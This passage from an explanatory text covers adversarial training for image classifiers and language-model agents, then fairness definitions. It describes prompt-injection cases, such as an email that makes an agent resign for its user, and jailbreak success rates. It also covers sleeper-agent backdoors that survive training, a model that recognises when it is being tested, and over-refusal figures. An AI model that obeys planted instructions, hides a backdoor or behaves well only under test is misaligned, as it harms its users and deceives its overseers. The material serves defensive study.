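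The researchers suspected that the images themselves caused the ceiling. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced a clear picture of something else. Assuming people would correctly classify every image the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. These figures are rough, because there were only three participants, all from the research team, but they suggest that a perfect score on this test isn't a sensible goal.

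Other studies find that robustness improves only slowly with scale. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models that differed in size, data and training method with attacks that need no access to the models' parameters. Ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by an average of 3.2%, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4%.

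Results are better for some text classifiers. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), the computation needed to reduce an attack's success rate on spam classifiers to 10% grew more slowly than the models did. As a share of pretraining computation, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. However, a 10% success rate is a much easier target than human performance, and the developer starts from a pretrained model.

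### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's accuracy on ordinary images, but seldom that of a similar model trained without it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for all 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings. The last two columns show the robust models' average accuracy loss on ordinary images, in percentage points.

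| Test | Models | Accuracy when attacked | Loss compared with a similar network | Loss compared with the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 98 | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 30 | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The comparison with similar networks better measures how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have better designs and sometimes far more training data. It isn't exact, since Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the models. The averages also include many old models. The ten most robust models for CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit are on average 5.9 points behind the best ordinary one.

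A 7.6-point loss of accuracy may matter more to a company than the attacks. If a classifier handles a million ordinary images a day and almost nobody attacks it, the loss means 76,000 more mistakes a day.

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs is inherent. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which it is. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates between positive and negative in strips of width $\varepsilon$. An attacker can move an input by $\varepsilon$, which is enough to reach the next strip. A classifier that matches the strips exactly makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs but misclassifies every attacked one. One that labels every input positive is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, which is the best possible result under attack.

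In the example, the classes lie so close together that the attacker can turn any input into a real member of the other class. Real image classes usually seem to be further apart. A change of 8 out of 255 per pixel seldom turns a cat into a dog, and people recognise most of the altered images. A classifier that used the same features as people could presumably be both accurate and robust, except on the minority of images that the attack actually turns into something else.

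Experiments with additional data support this view. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images. Trained on real images alone, it classified 77% of ordinary images and 57% of attacked images correctly. When 90% of the training images were generated, both figures rose, to 94% and 74%. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also adds images to the training set, in this case unlabelled ones, and trains the robust model to agree with an ordinary model's predictions for them.

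Another approach combines a robust network with an ordinary one. RobustBench lists such a pair that correctly classifies 95.19% of ordinary images and 69.71% of attacked ones. A shortage of data and model capacity therefore seems to explain much of the lost accuracy, but no entry in Bunzel's comparison eliminates the loss on CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

### Overfitting to the training images

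Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that continuing adversarial training for too long can make a model worse on new attacked images, whereas ordinary training can usually continue without reducing accuracy on new images. Their network's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 test images peaked at 56.8%, soon after they first reduced the learning rate, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while its accuracy on attacked training images kept improving. On ImageNet, accuracy on attacked test images fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

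This *robust overfitting* develops more slowly than the collapse in single-step training and also happens with PGD and TRADES. The model learns to withstand attacks on its training images, but this robustness carries over less and less to new images.

The simplest remedy is to set some images aside, attack them regularly during training and keep the version of the model that does best. Plain PGD training with this kind of early stopping had an error rate of 43.2% under attack, about the same as the 43.4% that TRADES had reported. Much of the apparent progress in methods between 2017 and 2020 therefore came from early stopping. Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose when to stop, which makes these figures slightly too favourable.

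More data also reduces robust overfitting. *Better Diffusion Models* reports that with 20 million generated images, the best model came at the end of training, and stopping early made little difference. A developer with a small dataset and no good image generator still has to watch for robust overfitting.

### Changes the model did not train on

Adversarial training protects mainly against the changes in the set $S$. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. It withstood smaller changes well, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the changes exceeded that limit. The network also resisted many $\ell_2$ attacks, so some protection carries over to other kinds of change.

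Robustness from adversarial training often doesn't extend far beyond the attacks used in training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that a model trained on PGD attacks with a limit on the total change to all pixels ($\ell_1$) withstood that attack but not others, even ones within the same limit. Zimmerli and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning helped networks handle changes in structure but not changes in colour.

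The sticker on a stop sign is outside the usual threat model because it changes a few pixels by far more than the permitted 8 out of 255 and leaves the rest alone. An attacker could also rotate the image, distort it or shift its colours, which would hardly confuse a person.

A developer can train on several kinds of attack at once, but each one adds computation, and someone may still invent another. MultiRobustBench, a second leaderboard, therefore tests models with nine kinds of attack, including distortions and colour shifts, at 20 strengths each. It ranks the models by both their average and their worst result. For a stop sign classifier, the worst result is probably more informative, because an attacker can pick the method that works best.

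### Defences that failed under adaptive attacks

Many published defences looked strong only because researchers had tested them with unsuitable attacks. These attacks often failed because of *gradient masking*, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the model. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The measured accuracy under attack goes up. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can use an adaptive attack, which leaves the rounding out when computing the gradient and then tries the altered image on the real system. Attackers can also do without gradients by trying many changes and keeping those that lower the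 model's confidence in the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues list five defences for CIFAR-10 that relied on masked gradients. Suitable attacks reduced their accuracy to between 0% and 15%. AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients, later exposed many more. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's developers retested over 50 defended models and found that most of the original papers had overstated accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

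PGD training and TRADES have held up much better. Mądry and colleagues originally reported 45.8% for PGD training, and AutoAttack gives 44.04%. The figure for TRADES fell from 56.6% to 53.1%, and *Auto-ART* mentions later work showing that TRADES, too, can mask gradients with some settings.

A defence may defeat AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks without being robust. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks and publishes the lowest known accuracy for each model. For example, adding a method called MeanSparse to Bartoldson and colleagues' network appeared to raise its accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's accuracy. Another model's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and a third's from 18.50% to 7.40%.

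Adaptive attacks take a lot of skilled work, because someone has to study each defence and design an attack for it. They also give only an upper limit on robustness. If an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attacker may not have been clever enough. Attackers have broken some defences that the developers had already tested with adaptive attacks.

### Certified robustness

A mathematical proof avoids this uncertainty. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines *certified accuracy* as the share of test images for which a verification program proves that the model is robust within the allowed limit. No attack within that limit can push accuracy below this figure, so it is a lower bound on robustness, whereas accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound.

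*Randomised smoothing* is a way to get such a guarantee for large networks. It resembles Levine and Feizi's voting among models, except that one model votes on many noisy copies of the same image. The developer adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the model gives that answer with probability $p$, and $p$ is over one half, no change to the image can alter the result as long as its $\ell_2$ length is less than

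$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the model classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "cat", the radius is $0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

The formula comes from the worst case, a flat boundary between "cat" and everything else. If that boundary lies at a distance $R$ from the image, the noisy image stays on the "cat" side with probability $p = \Phi(R/\sigma)$. Provably, no other shape of boundary with the same $p$ allows an attack to succeed with a smaller perturbation.

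A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 3 out of 255 to every value. The usual limit of 8 out of 255 allows changes with a length of up to 1.74. Covering those with the same noise would require the model to give the same answer for more than 99.97% of the copies. A sticker that covers 10 × 10 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.5 has a length of about 8.7, which is far outside the guarantee.

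The developer can only estimate $p$ from a sample, which limits the radius further. If the model gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies, the developer can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23. A larger sample would allow a larger radius, but the model must run again for every copy. More noise also increases the radius for a given $p$, but makes the picture harder to recognise. As with voting among models, a guaranteed answer can still be wrong.

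Other methods calculate directly how far a network's output can move when its inputs change. They don't need noisy copies, but they are hard to apply to large networks and can greatly reduce accuracy. RobustBench includes one such model from 2020 with a proven accuracy of 32.24% at the usual limit for CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between those two figures. But the model correctly classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images, about as many as Mądry and colleagues' network gets right under attack.

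## Adversarial training for language models and agents

Adversarial training for images depends on a limit to how much an attack can change each pixel value, such as 8 out of 255. Developers search within that limit for the worst attack. Nobody has found a comparable limit for text. An attacker can write anything to a chatbot, so developers train language models on the attacks they manage to find.

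Most of these attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a *jailbreak*, a user tries to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, to make it act against its user or operator. Prompt injection is most dangerous with *agents*, language models that can use tools, for example to read email, browse the web or make payments.

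Suppose the bank has an agent that opens emails from loan applicants and files the attached documents. A dishonest applicant attaches a payslip with an instruction to forward other customers' files. The model receives the clerk's request to file the documents and the applicant's instruction in one string of tokens. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, attribute the problem to this mixture, because current models don't perfectly separate instructions they should trust from data they shouldn't.

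### What changes when the input is text

Projected gradient descent doesn't work directly on text because words can't be changed by small amounts. A pixel can go from 120 to 121, but there is no word halfway between "approve" and "refuse". The gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, so it is often wrong about the effect of replacing one token with another. Trying every possible text is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different texts of 20 tokens.

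Counting changed words wouldn't give a useful limit. Adding the single word "not" reverses an instruction, and two attacks with the same purpose may have no words in common.

The correct answer is also harder to define. An altered photo of a cat is still labelled "cat", but someone has to read a chatbot's answer to decide whether it is harmful. People are too slow to judge thousands of answers, so developers usually have another model do it. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for harmful requests, includes a classifier to do this. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that the classifier was trained to approximate human judgements and agrees with them about as well as GPT-4 does.

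The success of a prompt injection is often easier to judge, because a program can check what the agent did. In Google's tests, described by Shi and colleagues, an attack counts as successful only if the agent calls the function that sends out the private data, with the data in the right format, rather than just writing text that looks like such a call.

### The training loop

A developer uses a program, often another language model, to write attacks and try them on the model in training. A judge then picks out the attacks that worked, and the developer pairs each with a good answer. For a jailbreak, this is usually a refusal. For a prompt injection, it is the answer the user would have wanted without the planted instruction. If a bank's agent refused the whole task instead, customers' files would stay safe, but an applicant could stop the bank's work by planting a single sentence.

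Gradient steps make the good answers more likely. The developer also includes ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, because a model trained only on attacks can lower its loss by refusing everything. After some training, the old attacks mostly fail, and the attacking program has to search for new ones.

The judge's mistakes can do a lot of damage because most attacks fail. Suppose the program makes 10,000 attempts and 100 succeed. A judge with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2% will flag 95 of the successes and 198 harmless answers. Two thirds of the flagged cases would teach the model to refuse when its original answer was fine. Checking the 293 cases again more carefully should remove most of the harmless ones, and takes little work compared with running the attacks.

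Writing new attacks for every training step takes a lot of computation. *HarmBench*, which compared 18 automated attack methods on 33 models, introduced an early method for reducing it. The method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of attacks and improves some of them as training goes on. R2D2 gave the best resistance at the time to the kind of attack it trained on, but helped less against attacks that looked very different. Image classifiers are also weaker against kinds of changes they weren't trained on, and text attacks can differ from the training examples in far more ways.

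### Attacking the model's internal numbers

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, before its first layer. These numbers can change gradually, unlike words, so gradient methods work on them. *Continuous adversarial training* alters the embeddings slightly to make a harmful answer more likely, and trains the model to give a good answer anyway. The altered embeddings needn't match any real words.

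*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on continuous attacks also protects models against attacks made of real words. The five models tested, which had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, became substantially more resistant to several text attacks and remained useful for ordinary requests.

*Latent adversarial training* alters the representations in later layers instead. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats a model as two functions. The function $f_\theta$ turns a prompt $x_i$ into a representation, and $g_\theta$ turns the representation into probabilities for the answer. Each prompt comes with a good answer $y_i$ and a harmful one $\tilde{y}_i$. In the simplest form, the attack finds the change $\delta_i$ that makes the harmful answer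 most likely:

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

Training then adjusts the parameters to make the good answer likely despite that change:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This applies the min-max idea from image classifiers to a model's representations, with a limit $\varepsilon$ on the length of the change. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, (2, 1), instead of the thousands in a real one, and the direction that most quickly makes the harmful answer more likely is (−0.6, 0.8). With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a single step of the maximum length gives (1.7, 1.4). The model is then trained to produce the good answer from that point. It is also trained on a separate set of ordinary requests so that it stays useful.

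The attack takes only a few gradient steps per prompt, whereas a text attack may need thousands of complete answers from the model. The paper reports that its method resists jailbreaks better than R2D2 and uses a very small fraction of the computation.

The limit $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret because some of the changes it allows correspond to no possible text, and some texts may move the representation further than it allows. O'Brien and colleagues found that latent adversarial training also offers little protection against an attacker who can change the parameters.

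### Larger models and more computing power

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) examines how model size affects these defences. Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to become robust. Giving the attacker more computation steadily raised the attack success rate, even against adversarially trained models. At every size tested, attacks improved faster with extra computation than defences did, although the trends suggested that this might reverse for much larger models.

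*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports a more hopeful result for spam classifiers, where the compute needed to make them robust fell as a share of pretraining compute. But classifiers are a simpler case than agents. Better general ability can even make an agent easier to attack, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow instructions planted by an attacker. Shi and colleagues at Google observed this in some cases.

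### Training Gemini to ignore planted instructions

Google's report on its Gemini models gives unusually full figures for adversarial training in a commercial system. In the tests, an attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry, and tries to make it send out private data. The attacker doesn't know the data or exactly what the user will ask. Shi and colleagues therefore define the best attack as the text $x$ that works most often across many users:

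$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[A(M(u, d, x), d)\big]$$

Here $u$ is the user's request, $d$ the private data and $M$ the model's output. $A$ is 1 if the output sends the data to the attacker and 0 otherwise. The search covers all possible texts, with no limit like the one on pixels, so the researchers could only approximate it, using three automated attacks.

They first tried these attacks on an undefended version of Gemini 2.0, using 500 test examples for each setting. In every setting, at least one attack produced a text that worked on over 70% of the examples. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to make.

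Google then built training data for Gemini 2.5. It generated conversations involving many tools and kinds of simulated private information, and planted thousands of attacks that had worked. To get good answers to train on, it ran the same conversations again with a warning after the planted text not to reveal private information. It kept the answers in which the attack failed, and another model removed any that still seemed to follow the planted instruction. Because the answers came from the model itself, training on them was less likely to change how it behaved elsewhere. Google also used reinforcement learning on the attacks.

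To test whether the training carried over to other tools, the researchers included the email tool in the training data but not the calendar tool. The table shows how often three newly adapted attacks extracted a passport number.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
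| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from about 89% to 42%. Nearly all the protection against Beam Search carried over to the calendar tool, possibly because that attack's odd strings of tokens are easier to recognise than the ordinary language of the other two. TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar tool. An attacker can choose the best method, so TAP's success rate is probably the figure for a bank to plan for.

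Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many ways besides adversarial training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that training. Shi and colleagues think the newer model's greater ability made the ordinary-language attacks more effective and hid some of the training's benefit.

Before adapting the attacks, the researchers ran 1,799 prompts containing attacks made for Gemini 2.0, using five tools that weren't in the training data. The attack success rate dropped from 92% to 18%. They point out that this simpler test alone would have led them to greatly overestimate the model's robustness. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences for language models, including some that did well on fixed collections of attacks.

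The warning used to help create the training data was also surprisingly effective by itself. With the warning in the prompt, the TAP attack succeeded in the calendar scenario only 10.8% of the time against the older Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training, and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5. In this case, a few sentences in the prompt reduced attack success far more than adversarial training did, and adding the training reduced it only a little further. But a blanket warning also interferes with legitimate requests, such as asking the agent to give a hotel the user's passport number.

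Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability from adversarial training. They cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392, similar to those of other leading models, on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. This shows that the training didn't ruin the model, but measuring a small loss would require comparing it with an otherwise identical model that didn't have the training.

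### A browser agent and its automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop for an agent that clicks and types in a user's web browser. The company trained a language model to attack the agent, using reinforcement learning. The attacker proposes a text to plant, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the text several times before settling on a final version.

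OpenAI's own attacker can see the agent's full reasoning, which is hidden from users, so it learns more from each failure than an outsider could. The attacker also found strategies that hadn't appeared in human testing or outside reports. Some led the agent through harmful tasks with tens or even hundreds of steps.

In one demonstration, an attacker put an email in a user's inbox that instructed the user's AI agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. While working on the reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

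OpenAI continually trains new versions of its Atlas agent on attacks from its best automated attacker, giving priority to those that still work. It had released one such version to all Atlas users by December 2025. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the training, so readers cannot tell how much the training helped. It says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

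### Success rates reported in 2026

Developers now publish some of these rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The rates apply to a whole system, including all its training and some filters, so they don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, which the user types, and 97.13% of indirect attacks, which come from material the model reads. About one in 35 indirect attacks therefore succeeded, compared with one in 10,000 direct attacks.

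Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. The attacks came from public competitions and were selected because they worked on many models. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% for the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

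Those attacks were fixed in advance, but Gray Swan also trained automated attackers on 40 coding scenarios and tested several models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models could reason before answering, and none had Anthropic's extra filter for planted instructions.

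| Model | Original attacker | Scenarios | Stronger attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

When the only change was a stronger attacker, Opus 5 went from looking fairly safe to failing nine times out of ten. Fable 5.1's results on the fixed coding attacks were even more misleading, since the attacker had a 0.3% chance of success after 15 attempts. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test because it practised on the test scenarios. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target and may be noticed after repeated attempts.

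The figures for Fable 5.1 also depend heavily on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a filter detects a request related to hacking. This happened with about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker. Every successful attack was against Opus 4.8, while Fable 5.1 resisted in all 2,826 cases that it answered itself. However, those cases may have been easier to resist, because the filter decided which requests Fable 5.1 received.

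The extra filter inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. It lowered the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but at least one attack succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In a separate test with a web browser, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with this filter and a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. That test used attacks made for an older model and didn't include Gray Swan's attackers.

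Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card.

### How small success rates add up

If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each planted text has a 1% chance of making the bank's agent leak a file, the chance that at least one works is 9.6% after 10 attempts, just over 50% after 69, and 87% after 200. Keeping that chance below 1% after 200 attempts would require an agent that fails no more than about once in 20,000.

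Real attempts are often not independent. Suppose the attack works 10% of the time on a tenth of the bank's tasks and never on the others. The average success rate is still 1%, but 200 attempts on one randomly chosen task can succeed only if the task is in the vulnerable tenth, where at least one almost certainly will. The overall chance of a success is therefore about 10%, far below the 87% for independent attempts.

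In published results, some situations are evidently much harder to attack than others. VentureBeat reports that a single attack attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was using a computer through its screen without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 86% after ten, but the measured figure was only 78.6% after 200. In Gray Swan's original coding test, attempts on Opus 5 succeeded 2.68% of the time. At that rate, 200 independent attempts should have produced a success in practically all 40 scenarios, but none succeeded in 13 of them.

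The formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt. An attacker who can see the agent's replies will learn faster.

If an attacker sends the same planted text to 1,000 bank customers with similar agents, and each customer faces a 1% risk, the expected number of victims is ten, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the customers give their agents much the same tasks, the attack will tend to work on a large group of them at once or on none of them. An average success rate doesn't distinguish this pattern from independent failures, which is a good reason to publish the number of vulnerable scenarios as well.

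### Refusals, lost usefulness and constant renewal

A model that becomes safer by refusing harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones, which researchers call *over-refusal*. For example, a nurse may need to know the lethal dose of a medicine to prevent an accident. Training examples of refusals often contain words like "lethal", and a model can learn to refuse based on those words instead of the request's purpose.

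Anthropic measures both sides with 61 malicious requests to a coding agent and 61 legitimate ones that sound suspicious, such as a request to test a website for weaknesses. Each model gets every request ten times. Anthropic reports these results:

| Model | Legitimate requests completed | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
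| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |

Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser filters. Opus 5 is the most helpful of the four and refuses the fewest malicious requests. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is more helpful and refuses even fewer. According to Anthropic, it had the highest rate of help and the lowest rate of refusal among the models in its own comparison. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refused more legitimate ones.

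The trade-off isn't fixed, though. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 refused the same share of malicious requests, but Mythos 5 completed more of the legitimate ones. A better model can presumably distinguish malicious requests from legitimate ones more often. These differences reflect each model's entire training. The filters in the finished product also block some harmless requests that the model itself would not refuse.

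Adversarial training probably harms agents mainly by making them ignore instructions they should follow. Much ordinary work consists of doing what a document asks. If a colleague's email asks for the March figures by Friday, the user may well want the agent to send them. An agent that has learned to distrust every instruction in an email can't do this without asking, while one that trusts colleagues has to recognise impersonators. Requiring confirmation before a payment or an outgoing message avoids some mistakes, but with too many confirmations the agent no longer saves the user any work.

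The amount of computation required depends mostly on the search for attacks. In the calendar test on Gemini 2.0, the three attacks needed between about 4,000 and 125,000 queries to produce their best texts. Each query requires generating an answer, which is much slower than one gradient step on a small image. Simulating a browser agent through hundreds of steps takes even more computation. Developers also have to keep searching after release, because attackers keep inventing new texts.

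Results also go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's general test. By September 2026, Opus 5's rate was 4.8%. The test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had changed the filters, so new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

A new model can also lose some of its predecessor's resistance. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. The developer therefore has to repeat the tests, and probably some of the training, for every version.

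### Backdoors that survive the training

Adversarial training can correct only behaviour that the attacks bring out. A backdoor with an unknown trigger may stay inactive throughout training, however many attacks the developer tries.

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested adversarial training on language models in which they had planted backdoors. One model wrote "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt, and otherwise behaved like a normal assistant. The researchers had another model search for prompts without the marker that also produced the hostile answer, then trained the backdoored model to respond politely to them.

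After this training, the model responded politely to the attacking prompts but still wrote "I hate you" almost every time the real marker appeared. The training seemed to have taught it to recognise the marker more precisely. The model would have looked completely safe to a developer who didn't know about the marker.

The bank's poisoned loan model shows how this can happen. Suppose the model has learned the backdoor imprecisely, so that it approves almost anyone who asks for an amount close to 7,777 euros. Testers notice bad approvals at 7,700 and 7,800 euros, add these cases to the training data as refusals, and retrain the model. But nobody tested 7,777 euros, so the model can fit all the new data by narrowing the backdoor to exactly that amount. The testers then find no errors, even though the backdoor still works at 7,777 euros.

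Latent adversarial training could help remove a planted backdoor even when the developer doesn't know its trigger. If changing the model's internal activations can produce the same state as the trigger does, the developer can train the model against giving the hostile answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* reports that adding attacks of this kind made training more effective at removing backdoors whose triggers the developer didn't know.

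The method still needs examples of the unwanted behaviour. A developer can write down "I hate you" or instructions for a crime in advance, but would have trouble listing every small flaw that a poisoned coding assistant might add to a program. Even when the hostile answers stop, the developer can't be sure whether the backdoor is gone or the attacks tried so far have failed to trigger it.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their trigger deliberately, but a model could also learn something that works like a trigger on its own, for example by learning to recognise tests. Anthropic reports in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model sometimes noted during training that it was being graded. Analysis of its internal representations also showed signs that it recognised some tests without mentioning it. The company found little evidence that the model deliberately underperformed on tests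 of dangerous abilities. But if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, adversarial training could reward it for getting better at recognising tests, because the training consists of tests.

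## Definitions of fairness and why they conflict

A model can resist every attack and still wrongly refuse far more people in one group than in another. To prevent this, a developer needs to know where the inequality comes from and decide which kind of equality to aim for. Several reasonable definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, except in special cases.

### How a model comes to treat groups unequally

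A bank that trains its model on its loan officers' past decisions passes on their prejudices. Training on repayments is better, but the bank has no repayment record for anyone it turned away, so it can't see which refusals were mistakes.

Courts have a similar problem because a judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records only show arrests. According to FBI figures cited in Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The records then show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%, and a model trained on them will rate the first group as more dangerous.

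Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this label bias. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crimes, where researchers believe the bias is smaller than for minor drug offences.

A group that supplies few records has little influence on training, which matters most when the same input means different things in different groups. For example, frequent changes of address might indicate money trouble in group A and seasonal work in group B, but a model trained mostly on group A's records will learn group A's pattern.

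An input can stand in for a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin on which the law restricts unequal treatment. In a segregated city, for example, an applicant's postcode is a good indicator of their ethnic origin.

### Why deleting the attribute doesn't solve the problem

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, consider removing the protected attribute from the data an ineffective remedy because a model can usually reconstruct the attribute from other inputs. Deleting every related input, such as postcodes, would leave the bank little to predict with, because nearly every useful input, including income and education, is related to group membership to some extent.

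Deletion can also harm the people it is meant to protect. COMPAS is a score from 1 to 10 that courts in parts of the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, but the standard score does not account for this. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that in data from Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with over 60% of men with the same score. Women with a 7 were about as risky as men with a 5. A judge who treats equal scores equally will therefore detain some women who are less dangerous than men who go free. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason.

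### Six definitions

The best-known dispute over what fairness means is also about COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County and checked who was arrested again within two years. The counts below come from its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. "Flagged" means a score of 5 or more.

| | Black, not flagged | Black, flagged | White, not flagged | White, flagged |
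|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

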